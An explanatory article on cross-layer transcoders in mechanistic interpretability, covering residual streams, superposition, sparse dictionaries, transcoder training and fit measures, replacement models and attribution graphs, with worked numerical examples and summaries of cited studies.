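# Cross-layer transcoders and the matching of single sparse features to a concept direction in language models

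## Layers, sparse features and directions in a language model

A cross-layer transcoder is a tool for studying how a language model computes its output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines a network's internal activity and weights. It replaces part of the model with a very large set of simpler units called features. Many features respond to something a person can identify, such as place names or insults, and only a few are active at any moment.

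Other research represents a concept, such as toxicity, as a direction, a single vector in the space of the model's internal activations. Researchers estimate this vector from examples with and without the concept. If they also have the model's sparse features, they can check whether any single feature lines up with the direction and, if one does, ask whether that feature is the model's representation of toxicity.

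### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for each token position. The vector begins as an embedding, a fixed entry that the model looks up for that token. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts, an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron). Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

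x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets the layers pass information to one another. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

The attention sublayer takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the vector of the current token. The MLP sublayer transforms the vector at each position separately. It is harder to understand than attention, and it holds about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

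Because layers only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the sublayers have added so far, and a researcher can ask how much each component contributed. The individual entries of the vector have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Interpretability work on the residual stream therefore looks at directions rather than individual entries.

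### Measuring one vector against another

The basic operation for reading a direction is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In a toy stream with two entries, the dot product of a concept direction c = (0.6, 0.8) and a stream vector x = (3, 1) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Since c has length 1, x extends 2.6 units along c. The vector 2.6 × c = (1.56, 2.08) is the projection of x onto c, the part of x that lies in the concept direction. Any vector at right angles to c, such as (−4, 3), has a dot product of zero with c, whatever its length.

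Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). Here x has length √10, about 3.16, and its cosine similarity with c is 2.6 / 3.16, or 0.82.

These measures can rank two features in opposite orders. Suppose that, at activation strength 1, feature P adds (5, 0) to the stream and feature Q adds (0.3, 0.4). Q points exactly along the concept direction c, so its cosine similarity with c is 1, while P's is 0.6. But P moves the stream 3 units along c, and Q moves it only 0.5. A search would therefore rank Q above P by cosine similarity but below P by effect on the concept score.

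### What one neuron does

An MLP sublayer consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. Each neuron has a read vector r, a bias b (a single number) and a write vector w, and its contribution to the stream is

σ(r · x + b) w

where σ is a nonlinear function. The simplest choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The sublayer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a constant vector.

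With r = (1, −1), b = −0.5 and w = (0, 2), the stream vector (3, 1) gives 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the neuron adds (0, 3). The stream vector (1, 3) gives −2.5, ReLU turns that into zero, and the neuron adds nothing. (Real models rescale the stream before each read, and some, Llama 3 among them, use gated MLPs in which each neuron multiplies two reads together. The pattern of reading, filtering and writing stays.)

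The vectors r and w need not point the same way, so a neuron can detect one direction and write another. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons with a strongly negative cosine similarity between the two vectors. These neurons might erase information by detecting a direction and then subtracting it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers mostly can't understand a language model by reading it neuron by neuron, because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the modern discussion of the problem to vision models, where researchers found neurons that fired on unrelated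 things.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons (or, in the residual stream, more than the vector has entries). Each concept gets its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in tiny networks trained to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important concepts, at right angles, when the concepts were often present. When each concept was rarely present, they kept more than two, with overlapping directions.

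A small example shows why rarity helps. Five directions of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, are 72 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.31. A concept present at strength 1 therefore also registers as 0.31 on each neighbouring direction and −0.81 on the other two. These false readings are called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU sets all four false readings to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69. This method breaks down when several concepts are present together, which rarely happens if each is rare. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for enormous numbers of directions that are nearly at right angles, so the overlaps there can be much smaller than in this example.

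Polysemanticity can arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. They add that the methods it inspired can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features doesn't confirm it.

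### Sparse dictionaries

Those methods are called dictionary learning. They describe each activation vector as a sum of directions from a long list. The list has more directions than the vector has dimensions, so that many concepts can each have their own, and each sum uses only a few directions because few concepts are present in any one place.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was the form that made this popular for language models. Each of its features has an encoder vector e, which it reads with, and a decoder vector d, which it writes. Given an activation vector x, the SAE computes

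a = ReLU(e · x + b) for every feature

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + a constant vector

The number a is the feature's activation, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The activations are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero for any given x. Researchers train the SAE to minimise the squared distance between x and x̂, which makes the reconstruction accurate, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which encourages sparsity.

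The penalty applies to the sum of the activations, rather than the number of active features, because training works by following slopes and a count has none. Nudging an activation from 0.50 to 0.49, for example, leaves the count unchanged. An SAE could lower this penalty without activating fewer features by making all its activations tiny and its decoder vectors long, so researchers usually fix each decoder vector's length at 1. The penalty also pulls activations down even where a feature is plainly present, which Barez and colleagues call shrinkage. Several later designs avoid shrinkage, for instance by keeping only the k largest activations or by learning a threshold for each feature below which it counts as off.

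Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer model whose MLP sublayer has 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and argued that the typical feature was far easier to interpret than the typical neuron.

A feature, then, has the same anatomy as a neuron: something it reads, a threshold, something it writes. The difference is where it comes from. Training the language model produces the neurons, and they do the model's work. Features come out of a separate optimisation that a researcher runs afterwards, with a sparsity target that the researcher chose. (A transcoder has the same parts, but predicts an MLP sublayer's output from its input instead of reconstructing what it reads.)

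### Ablation and steering

A feature's activity on toxic text shows only a correlation, so researchers intervene to test whether the feature has an effect. In ablation, they set the feature's activation to zero and run the rest of the model. This removes the feature's contribution, a times d, from the sum, and whatever changes downstream depended on it. In steering, they add a vector to the activations, such as a multiple of a decoder vector or of a concept direction, and check whether the output shifts towards the concept.

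Both operations rely on what Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a direction can represent a concept, that projecting onto the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction influences behaviour accordingly. They regard this as a useful approximation with known exceptions. They also give an example of what a successful result leaves open. Researchers found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing harmful requests, but this does not show that the direction is the only way, or the complete way, in which the model represents refusal.

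### Does one feature carry the concept?

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used paired toxic and cleaned-up sentences to estimate a toxicity direction in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model whose residual stream has 2,304 entries. The dot product of that direction with the stream gives a toxicity score for any prompt. They then looked for the sparse features that produce the score. Dictionaries for this kind of work are large. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features, of which about a hundred were active at each token position.

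Given a direction for a concept and a dictionary of several hundred thousand features, one can rank the features by their cosine similarity to the direction. Some feature always ranks first, so a top rank alone is little evidence that the feature represents the concept. One would also want the feature to be active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent, and ablation and steering to have the effects expected from its label.

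A feature can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. Palit and colleagues found that one of the features contributing to the sentiment score is active on positive superlatives, including when those words are part of a name. Someone who saw it only on favourable film reviews, which it seems well suited to detecting, could easily label it "positive sentiment" and be partly wrong.

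A further difficulty is that researchers use "faithful" for two different properties. A feature is faithful to a concept such as toxicity if it tracks toxicity across the cases a person would call toxic and has the effects one would expect of a toxicity detector. A dictionary is faithful to the model if its features interact in a way that matches how the model itself gets from input to output, which Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness.

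A dictionary can be mechanistically faithful without containing any good concept units. For example, a dictionary made of the model's own neurons matches the model's computation exactly, but it still includes a single neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean.

The reverse case is harder to spot. A model might work out in steps over several layers that a sentence is insulting, while a dictionary contains one feature that detects the insult early and writes the final result directly. That feature could be an excellent toxicity detector, and the dictionary could reproduce the model's output, even though the steps in between are missing. Matching outputs can't rule this out. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can add correction terms that make their replacement model agree exactly with the original, but they say this does not guarantee the same mechanism.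 They test for that by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing how they respond.

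## How a transcoder stands in for an MLP sublayer

Suppose one sparse autoencoder has a feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP sublayer, and another has a feature of interest just after it. To find out whether the surname feature drives the later one, a researcher must trace its effect through the sublayer's neurons, usually a great many of them, each with its own nonlinearity. Switching the surname feature off on one prompt shows whether it mattered there, but not whether an English surname would have had the same effect, or whether Polish surnames have that effect in other texts.

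Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give this example as a reason for replacing the sublayer altogether. Others had suggested training a wider and sparser MLP to imitate the original, but had not explored the idea in detail. Dunefsky and colleagues trained these imitations, called transcoders, and worked out how to trace circuits through them. A circuit is a small part of the model's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour. They use a separate transcoder for each MLP sublayer. Researchers now call these per-layer transcoders, to distinguish them from cross-layer transcoders, whose features also write to later layers.

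### The transcoder and its loss

Let x be the vector that the MLP sublayer reads at one token position, after the model's usual rescaling, and let y = MLP(x) be the vector that the sublayer outputs. A transcoder with n features computes

aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ) for each feature i

ŷ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + d₀

Here eᵢ, bᵢ, aᵢ and dᵢ are the feature's encoder vector, bias, activation and decoder vector, as in an SAE. The constant vector d₀ is the same for every input, and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of y. Training adjusts the transcoder alone, so as to minimise the average over many tokens of

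|y − ŷ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The loss has the same two terms as an SAE's, one for reconstruction and one for sparsity, but the reconstruction target is the MLP's output. The researcher chooses λ, the weight on the sparsity term, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a less accurate prediction.

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 entries and each MLP sublayer has 3,072 neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 24,576 features, or 32 for each entry in the residual stream. They trained the transcoders they compared with SAEs on 60 million tokens of web text. For a model this small, one training run took about half an hour on a single GPU.

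An SAE trained on the MLP's output differs from a transcoder only in reading y instead of x, so it reconstructs the same vector it reads. One of its features can show, for example, that the output contains a direction for French text, but not what in the input led the MLP to write it. Because a transcoder predicts the output from the input, its encoder vectors describe what triggers each feature, and its decoder vectors describe what each feature writes to the residual stream.

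### Reading a link off the weights

Take feature i in an early transcoder and feature j in a later one, at the same token position. Feature j's activation depends on eⱼ · x′ + bⱼ, where x′ is the residual stream at the later layer. Since that stream is a sum, each part of it makes its own contribution to the dot product. If the early transcoder predicts its MLP accurately, the MLP's share of the stream is roughly a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + d₀, and the contribution of feature i to feature j is

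aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Only aᵢ changes from prompt to prompt.

Suppose the later feature has encoder vector (1, 2) and bias −1. The earlier transcoder has a feature for Polish surnames with decoder vector (2, 1), one for English surnames with decoder vector (1, 0), and one for digits with decoder vector (2, −1). The fixed parts of their links to the later feature are

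- Polish surnames: 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4
- English surnames: 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1
- digits: 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0

On some prompt, the Polish feature has activation 0.5, the digit feature 3 and the English feature 0, and the rest of the stream contributes 0.5. The later feature then receives 0.5 × 4 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so its activation is 1.5. The digit feature contributes nothing, although it is the most active. The weights also show, without another prompt, that English surnames excite the later feature but need four times as much activation as Polish ones for the same effect.

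No such fixed number exists for two SAE features with an MLP between them, because the effect of one on the other depends on which neurons are active. The transcoder still has a nonlinearity, but it sits inside each feature, between the encoder and the decoder, so the path from one feature to the next is linear.

The formula assumes that the later feature is active, since ReLU hides any contribution to a feature that stays at zero. It also ignores the rescaling before each MLP, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as multiplication by a constant that they measure on the prompt. That constant is the same for everything feeding into a given feature at a given token, so ignoring it doesn't change the relative sizes of the contributions. A large fixed part matters only if the model uses it, and two features with closely matching vectors may never be active in the same text.

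Links can also run through attention, from one token position to another. An attention head (one of the units in an attention sublayer) multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix W and by an attention weight that depends on the prompt. The contribution becomes the attention weight times aᵢ times (Wdᵢ · eⱼ), where the term in parentheses is again fixed. The method takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain why the head attended where it did.

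Similarly, the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's embedding shows which tokens activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much this could reveal by interpreting features without reading any of the text that activated them. In one trial, they traced a feature in the ninth of the model's 12 layers back to earlier features for a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations. They then checked the text, and the strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They report only a handful of such trials and say that more systematic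 analysis would make a stronger case.

### The first comparisons

To check whether transcoder features were as interpretable as SAE features, the same researchers drew 50 features at random from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained at the same layer of the open model Pythia-410M. They trained the SAE on the MLP's input so that both encoders received the same input. Raters looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the SAE.

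| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pattern | 41 | 38 |
| Possible pattern | 8 | 8 |
| No pattern | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features on each side, the difference between 41 and 38 is well within chance. A larger difference was that, among the features with a clear pattern, 16 of the SAE's seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared the accuracy of transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They replaced the output of one MLP with either a transcoder's prediction or an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. At similar numbers of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better. They tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched them. But an SAE's input is the same vector it has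 to reproduce, so even equal accuracy is a good result for the transcoder.

Dunefsky and colleagues' main case study uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", after which GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced this behaviour to particular attention heads and MLPs, including the MLP in layer 10 (counting from zero). Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and picked out the features in that MLP's transcoder whose activations varied most. The top three each responded to a range of years and raised the scores of the years that followed. Features for two-digit numbers in the first layer fed into the selected features through one attention head in layer 9.

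They then kept only the k most variable features, set the rest to zero and measured how strongly the model still preferred later years to earlier ones. They did the same with the k most variable MLP neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better. A handful of features recovered most of the original performance, while the MLP needed many more neurons to do so. Performance dropped sharply once the 24th feature was included, which raised the scores of all years about equally. They also plotted the curve without this feature, but they could identify it as harmful only after seeing the drop. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP on this task.

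### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

Those transcoders used ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the activations, which causes the same shrinkage problem as in SAEs. Later transcoders often use TopK, which keeps the k largest values at each token, or JumpReLU, which keeps a value only if it exceeds that feature's learned threshold. The table shows what each rule does to four features, with JumpReLU thresholds of 0.5, 0.1, 1 and 1.

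| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e · x + b | −1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| JumpReLU | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

TopK fixes the number of active features in advance, so it needs no sparsity penalty, but it uses the same number for easy and hard tokens. JumpReLU can vary the number, and it is usually trained with a penalty on the count of active features. Optimizing that penalty requires an artificial gradient near each threshold.

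Researchers disagree about whether JumpReLU or TopK is better. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) chose JumpReLU for the large set of SAEs and transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2*. They regard it as slightly better at balancing accuracy and sparsity, and it also let them penalise features that are active too often. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found TopK better when they trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base. Their JumpReLU version left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained with 452 active features per token across all layers, while a plain TopK version left 27.6% unexplained with 360. JumpReLU also left 41% of its features dead, compared with 3% for TopK, where a dead feature is one that had not fired in roughly the last 8 million training tokens.

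Zhuo and colleagues were proposing their own TopK method, and they report that JumpReLU is sensitive to the strength of its penalty, so a different setting might have narrowed the gap. Dead features still leave fewer candidates for anyone searching a dictionary for a concept. If 41% of a dictionary's 100,000 features are dead, only 59,000 candidates remain.

### Two ways to measure the fit

"Variance unexplained" is the most common measure of how well a transcoder predicts its MLP. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

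FVU = average of |y − ŷ|² / average of |y − ȳ|²

where ȳ is the MLP's average output. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. It is possible to do worse than 1.

Other measures look at what happens to the model's predictions when the transcoder takes over from the MLP. One is the increase in the model's loss, which is how Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after:

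KL = sum over all tokens t of p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the original model's probability for token t and q(t) is the probability with the transcoder in place. Suppose the original model gives "an" a probability of 0.9 and "a" a probability of 0.1, and the transcoder makes both 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The change in loss depends on which word comes next in the text. It is +0.59 if the word is "an" and −1.61 if the word is "a", so over many tokens the increases and decreases can cancel. KL divergence is never negative, so its average can show changes that the average loss does not.

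A low FVU doesn't guarantee a low KL divergence, because FVU measures the size of the transcoder's errors, not their effect on the model's predictions. Suppose an MLP output has two independent entries with variances 99 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A transcoder that reproduces the first entry exactly and always predicts the mean of the second has an FVU of 1%, but loses all the information that later layers use. A transcoder that does the reverse has an FVU of 99%, but leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

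In practice, McDougall and colleagues found that their SAEs had roughly the same FVU at different places in the model, but those on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that a small set of MLP neurons with a trained correction had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. One remedy is to train on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence, as McDougall and colleagues did when they fine-tuned some of their dictionaries.

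An average FVU can also hide large differences between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features in every layer, FVU was between about 5% and 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. A concept that the model writes in those middle layers could lie partly in the unexplained variance, and a search through the features would miss that part.

### Per-layer transcoders in current use

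*Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has some transcoders with about 16,000 features and others with about 256,000, trained to have about 10 or 100 features active at a time. It includes transcoders for both the base models and the ones trained to follow instructions.

Each size also comes with and without a skip connection, which adds a term Sx to the prediction, where S is a learned matrix. This term covers the linear part of what the MLP does, and the features cover the rest. The skip connection improves FVU but makes it harder to match features to concepts. If the MLP passes a concept on through a linear map, the skip term can carry it, so no feature has to represent it.

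Another set covers Alibaba's Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ReLU and 163,840 features per layer. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used it to study memory in AI agents. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used it to test whether these models select a word before they write the words leading up to it. In one task, the model completes prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with an answer such as "an accountant". It can reliably choose between "a" and "an" only if it has already selected the noun. The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

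Hanna and Ameisen traced the links between active features on each prompt and found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". To test these planning features, they kept the real MLPs running and changed only the features' contributions to the output. Switching the planning features off made the models worse at prompts that call for "an". Multiplying their activations by five on prompts the models had got wrong made the models much better, while boosting random features didn't help. Neither switching off nor boosting the planning features did much on prompts that call for "a", the more common article.

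The accountant planning features work partly through later features that promote an article, as the traced links had suggested. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features also raise the score of "an" directly by boosting them while holding all the other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Because the interventions changed all the planning features for a prompt at once, they don't show that any single one stands for "accountant".

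A second task, completing rhyming couplets, gave less evidence of planning. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the rest of that line suited the new rhyme no better than the line they wrote without the intervention. The models used several features for each rhyme rather than one. For words ending like "stayed", one set of features represented the vowel and another the final consonant.

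## How cross-layer transcoders work and what they replace

A per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own MLP sublayer. If several consecutive layers write nearly the same thing to the residual stream, each layer's transcoder needs its own feature for it, and anyone tracing the computation has to follow a chain of near-copies. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in an 18-layer language model given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, one seven-step path through the model consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. When they used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can also write to later layers, Copenhagen features in the first layer replaced the whole chain.

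The repetition is probably related to how transformers rescale the stream. Heimersheim and Turner found that in GPT-2 and several other models, the vectors in the residual stream grow exponentially longer from layer to layer. Each sublayer rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so a write of fixed length has less effect in later layers. For example, a write of length 1 is a tenth as long as a stream vector of length 10, but a fortieth as long as one of length 40. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that this growth makes room for new information without erasing the old. Anything that later layers still need then has to be written again, more strongly.

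The idea of sharing features between layers came from a 2024 research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues). It introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reads from and writes to several layers at once. In one hypothetical example, two features stay in the residual stream for a few layers while MLPs combine them into a third. Separate SAEs at each layer would find 13 features in this example, while an ideal crosscoder would find three.

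Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on every layer of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a lower loss, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss. The direction in which a feature wrote also often changed a lot from layer to layer, even across layers where the feature wrote strongly. In the same note, they described early experiments with CLTs and warned that a causal explanation based on such features probably differs from the model's actual mechanism.

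### The equations

Number the layers from 1 to L. Let x(ℓ) be the vector that the MLP in layer ℓ reads, y(ℓ) the vector it outputs, and a(ℓ) the list of activations of all the features in layer ℓ. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained, these activations are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where each row of the matrix E(ℓ) is one feature's encoder vector. A per-layer transcoder reads in the same way. The change comes in the reconstruction of the MLP's output:

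ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The columns of D(k→ℓ) are the decoder vectors that features in layer k use to write to layer ℓ. In a model with 26 layers, a feature in layer 3 has one encoder vector and 24 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 26, and the decoder vectors can point in different directions. The feature has only one activation per token, computed from the residual stream at layer 3, so the model's computation between layers 3 and 20 can't change what the feature writes to layer 20.

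If every matrix D(k→ℓ) with k smaller than ℓ is zero, the CLT reduces to an ordinary set of per-layer transcoders. A CLT can therefore represent anything that per-layer transcoders of the same width can, and training determines how much it uses the extra connections.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

reconstruction loss = |y(1) − ŷ(1)|² + |y(2) − ŷ(2)|² + … + |y(L) − ŷ(L)|²

sparsity penalty = λ × the sum over all features i of tanh(c |dᵢ| aᵢ)

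Here dᵢ is the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end, |dᵢ| is its length, and the researcher chooses λ and c.

The reconstruction loss covers every layer because a dictionary trained only on the model's final output could reproduce it through any series of steps. Matching each MLP's output limits the possible steps, and Ameisen and colleagues hope this makes the CLT more likely to use the model's own mechanisms. All the layers have to train together because the features in layer 5 only need to supply the part of that layer's MLP output that features in layers 1 to 4 have not already supplied.

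Tanh is almost linear near zero and levels off at 1. It is about 0.10 at 0.1, 0.76 at 1 and 0.995 at 3. A clearly active feature therefore adds about 1 to the penalty, however strong it is, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features but still has a gradient that training can use. It should also cause less shrinkage than a penalty on the plain sum of activations, because weakening a strong feature barely lowers the penalty.

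The factor |dᵢ|, the length of the feature's decoder vector, stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. SAE researchers prevent this by fixing each decoder vector's length.

Concatenating the decoder vectors also lets the transcoder reduce its sparsity penalty by merging features. Suppose that c is 1 and two features in neighbouring layers, with decoder vectors of length 3 and 4, always fire together with activation 1. As separate features, they have a total penalty of tanh(3) + tanh(4), or about 1.99. As one feature with two decoder vectors, they have a combined length of √(9 + 16) = 5 and a penalty of tanh(5), or about 1.00. The reduction is the same whether the model computed the information once and passed it on or recomputed it in each layer.

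### What the extra decoders cost

For a model with L layers, per-layer transcoders need L decoder matrices and a CLT needs L(L + 1)/2. With the dimensions of Gemma-2-2B (26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 entries) and 16,384 features per layer, each decoder matrix has 16,384 × 2,304 parameters, about 37.7 million.

| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 425,984 | 425,984 |
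| Decoder matrices | 26 | 351 |
| Decoder parameters | 1.0 billion | 13.2 billion |
| Encoder parameters | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |

The CLT has several times as many parameters as the model it is meant to explain. Memory is the tightest constraint, according to a joint report on circuit tracing by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. They could store the parameters in 16 bits, but the Adam optimizer also keeps two running averages for each parameter, and training became unstable unless these were stored in 32 bits (though an 8-bit format worked in some cases). That comes to 10 bytes per parameter, so the CLT in the table takes about 142 gigabytes before any activations or gradients, while the per-layer transcoders take about 20. Per-layer transcoders can also be trained one layer at a time, whereas a CLT can't.

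Computation is easier to reduce than memory. Few features are active at each token, so a program can avoid most of the decoder arithmetic by skipping the inactive ones. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, without this shortcut, training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B on a billion tokens would take roughly 210 hours on one H100 GPU. For Gemma-2-9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,844 hours.

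### The replacement model

A researcher can use a trained CLT to run the language model without its MLPs. Attention works as usual. At each layer, the CLT's features read the residual stream where the MLP would have read it. Features in that layer and earlier ones write to the layer, and the sum of what they write replaces the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model.

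The replacement model is a harder test of the CLT than reconstructing one MLP at a time. The CLT is trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it reads a residual stream that already contains its own errors from earlier layers. Those errors can grow as they pass through later layers.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. On the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of test cases, so the reconstruction error was enough to change the top choice in the other half.

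Ameisen and colleagues drew their test cases from random passages in a public dataset, keeping only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, to remove "boring" tokens. Leaving out near-certain predictions probably lowers the match rate, since those are the easiest to reproduce, while leaving out incorrect predictions may raise it. The match rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the two models would agree over a whole page.

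### A local model for one prompt

A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is unreliable for explaining why the original gave a particular answer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the general one in two ways.

The local replacement model reuses the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run on a given prompt, and keeps them fixed even if the features change. At every layer and token position, it also adds a constant error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the CLT's reconstruction. If the MLP's output is (2, 1) and the CLT's reconstruction is (1.5, 1.2), the error term is (0.5, −0.2).

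On that prompt, the local replacement model produces exactly the same activations and output probabilities as the original, because the error terms make up any difference. A dictionary with no features would match just as well, with error terms equal to the MLP outputs, so the match is no evidence that the features work the way the model does. The construction does leave the threshold in each feature as the only nonlinearity, so every effect of one feature on another splits into parts that sum to the total.

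### Edges in an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each token position, the error terms and a few likely next tokens. Each edge gives the size of one node's direct effect on another. A researcher can also use the graph to trace effects on another quantity, such as a concept score.

Take a source feature s in layer ℓₛ and a target feature t in a later layer ℓₜ. Before the threshold, the target's value is eₜ · x, where eₜ is its encoder vector and x is the stream it reads. With attention and rescaling fixed, x is a sum of the embeddings, the features' writes and the error terms, each carried forward by multiplication with fixed matrices. Write dₛ(ℓ) for the decoder vector with which s writes to layer ℓ, and J(ℓ) for the matrix that carries this write to the place where t reads. The share of x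 that comes from s is then

aₛ × (J(ℓₛ) dₛ(ℓₛ) + … + J(ℓₜ − 1) dₛ(ℓₜ − 1))

and taking the dot product with eₜ gives the edge weight:

A(s→t) = aₛ × the sum over ℓ from ℓₛ to ℓₜ − 1 of eₜ · J(ℓ) dₛ(ℓ)

The sum stops at layer ℓₜ − 1 because the MLP in layer ℓₜ adds its output to the residual stream only after t has read from it. The matrix J(ℓ) sums over every path from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature, either directly along the residual stream or through one or more attention heads.

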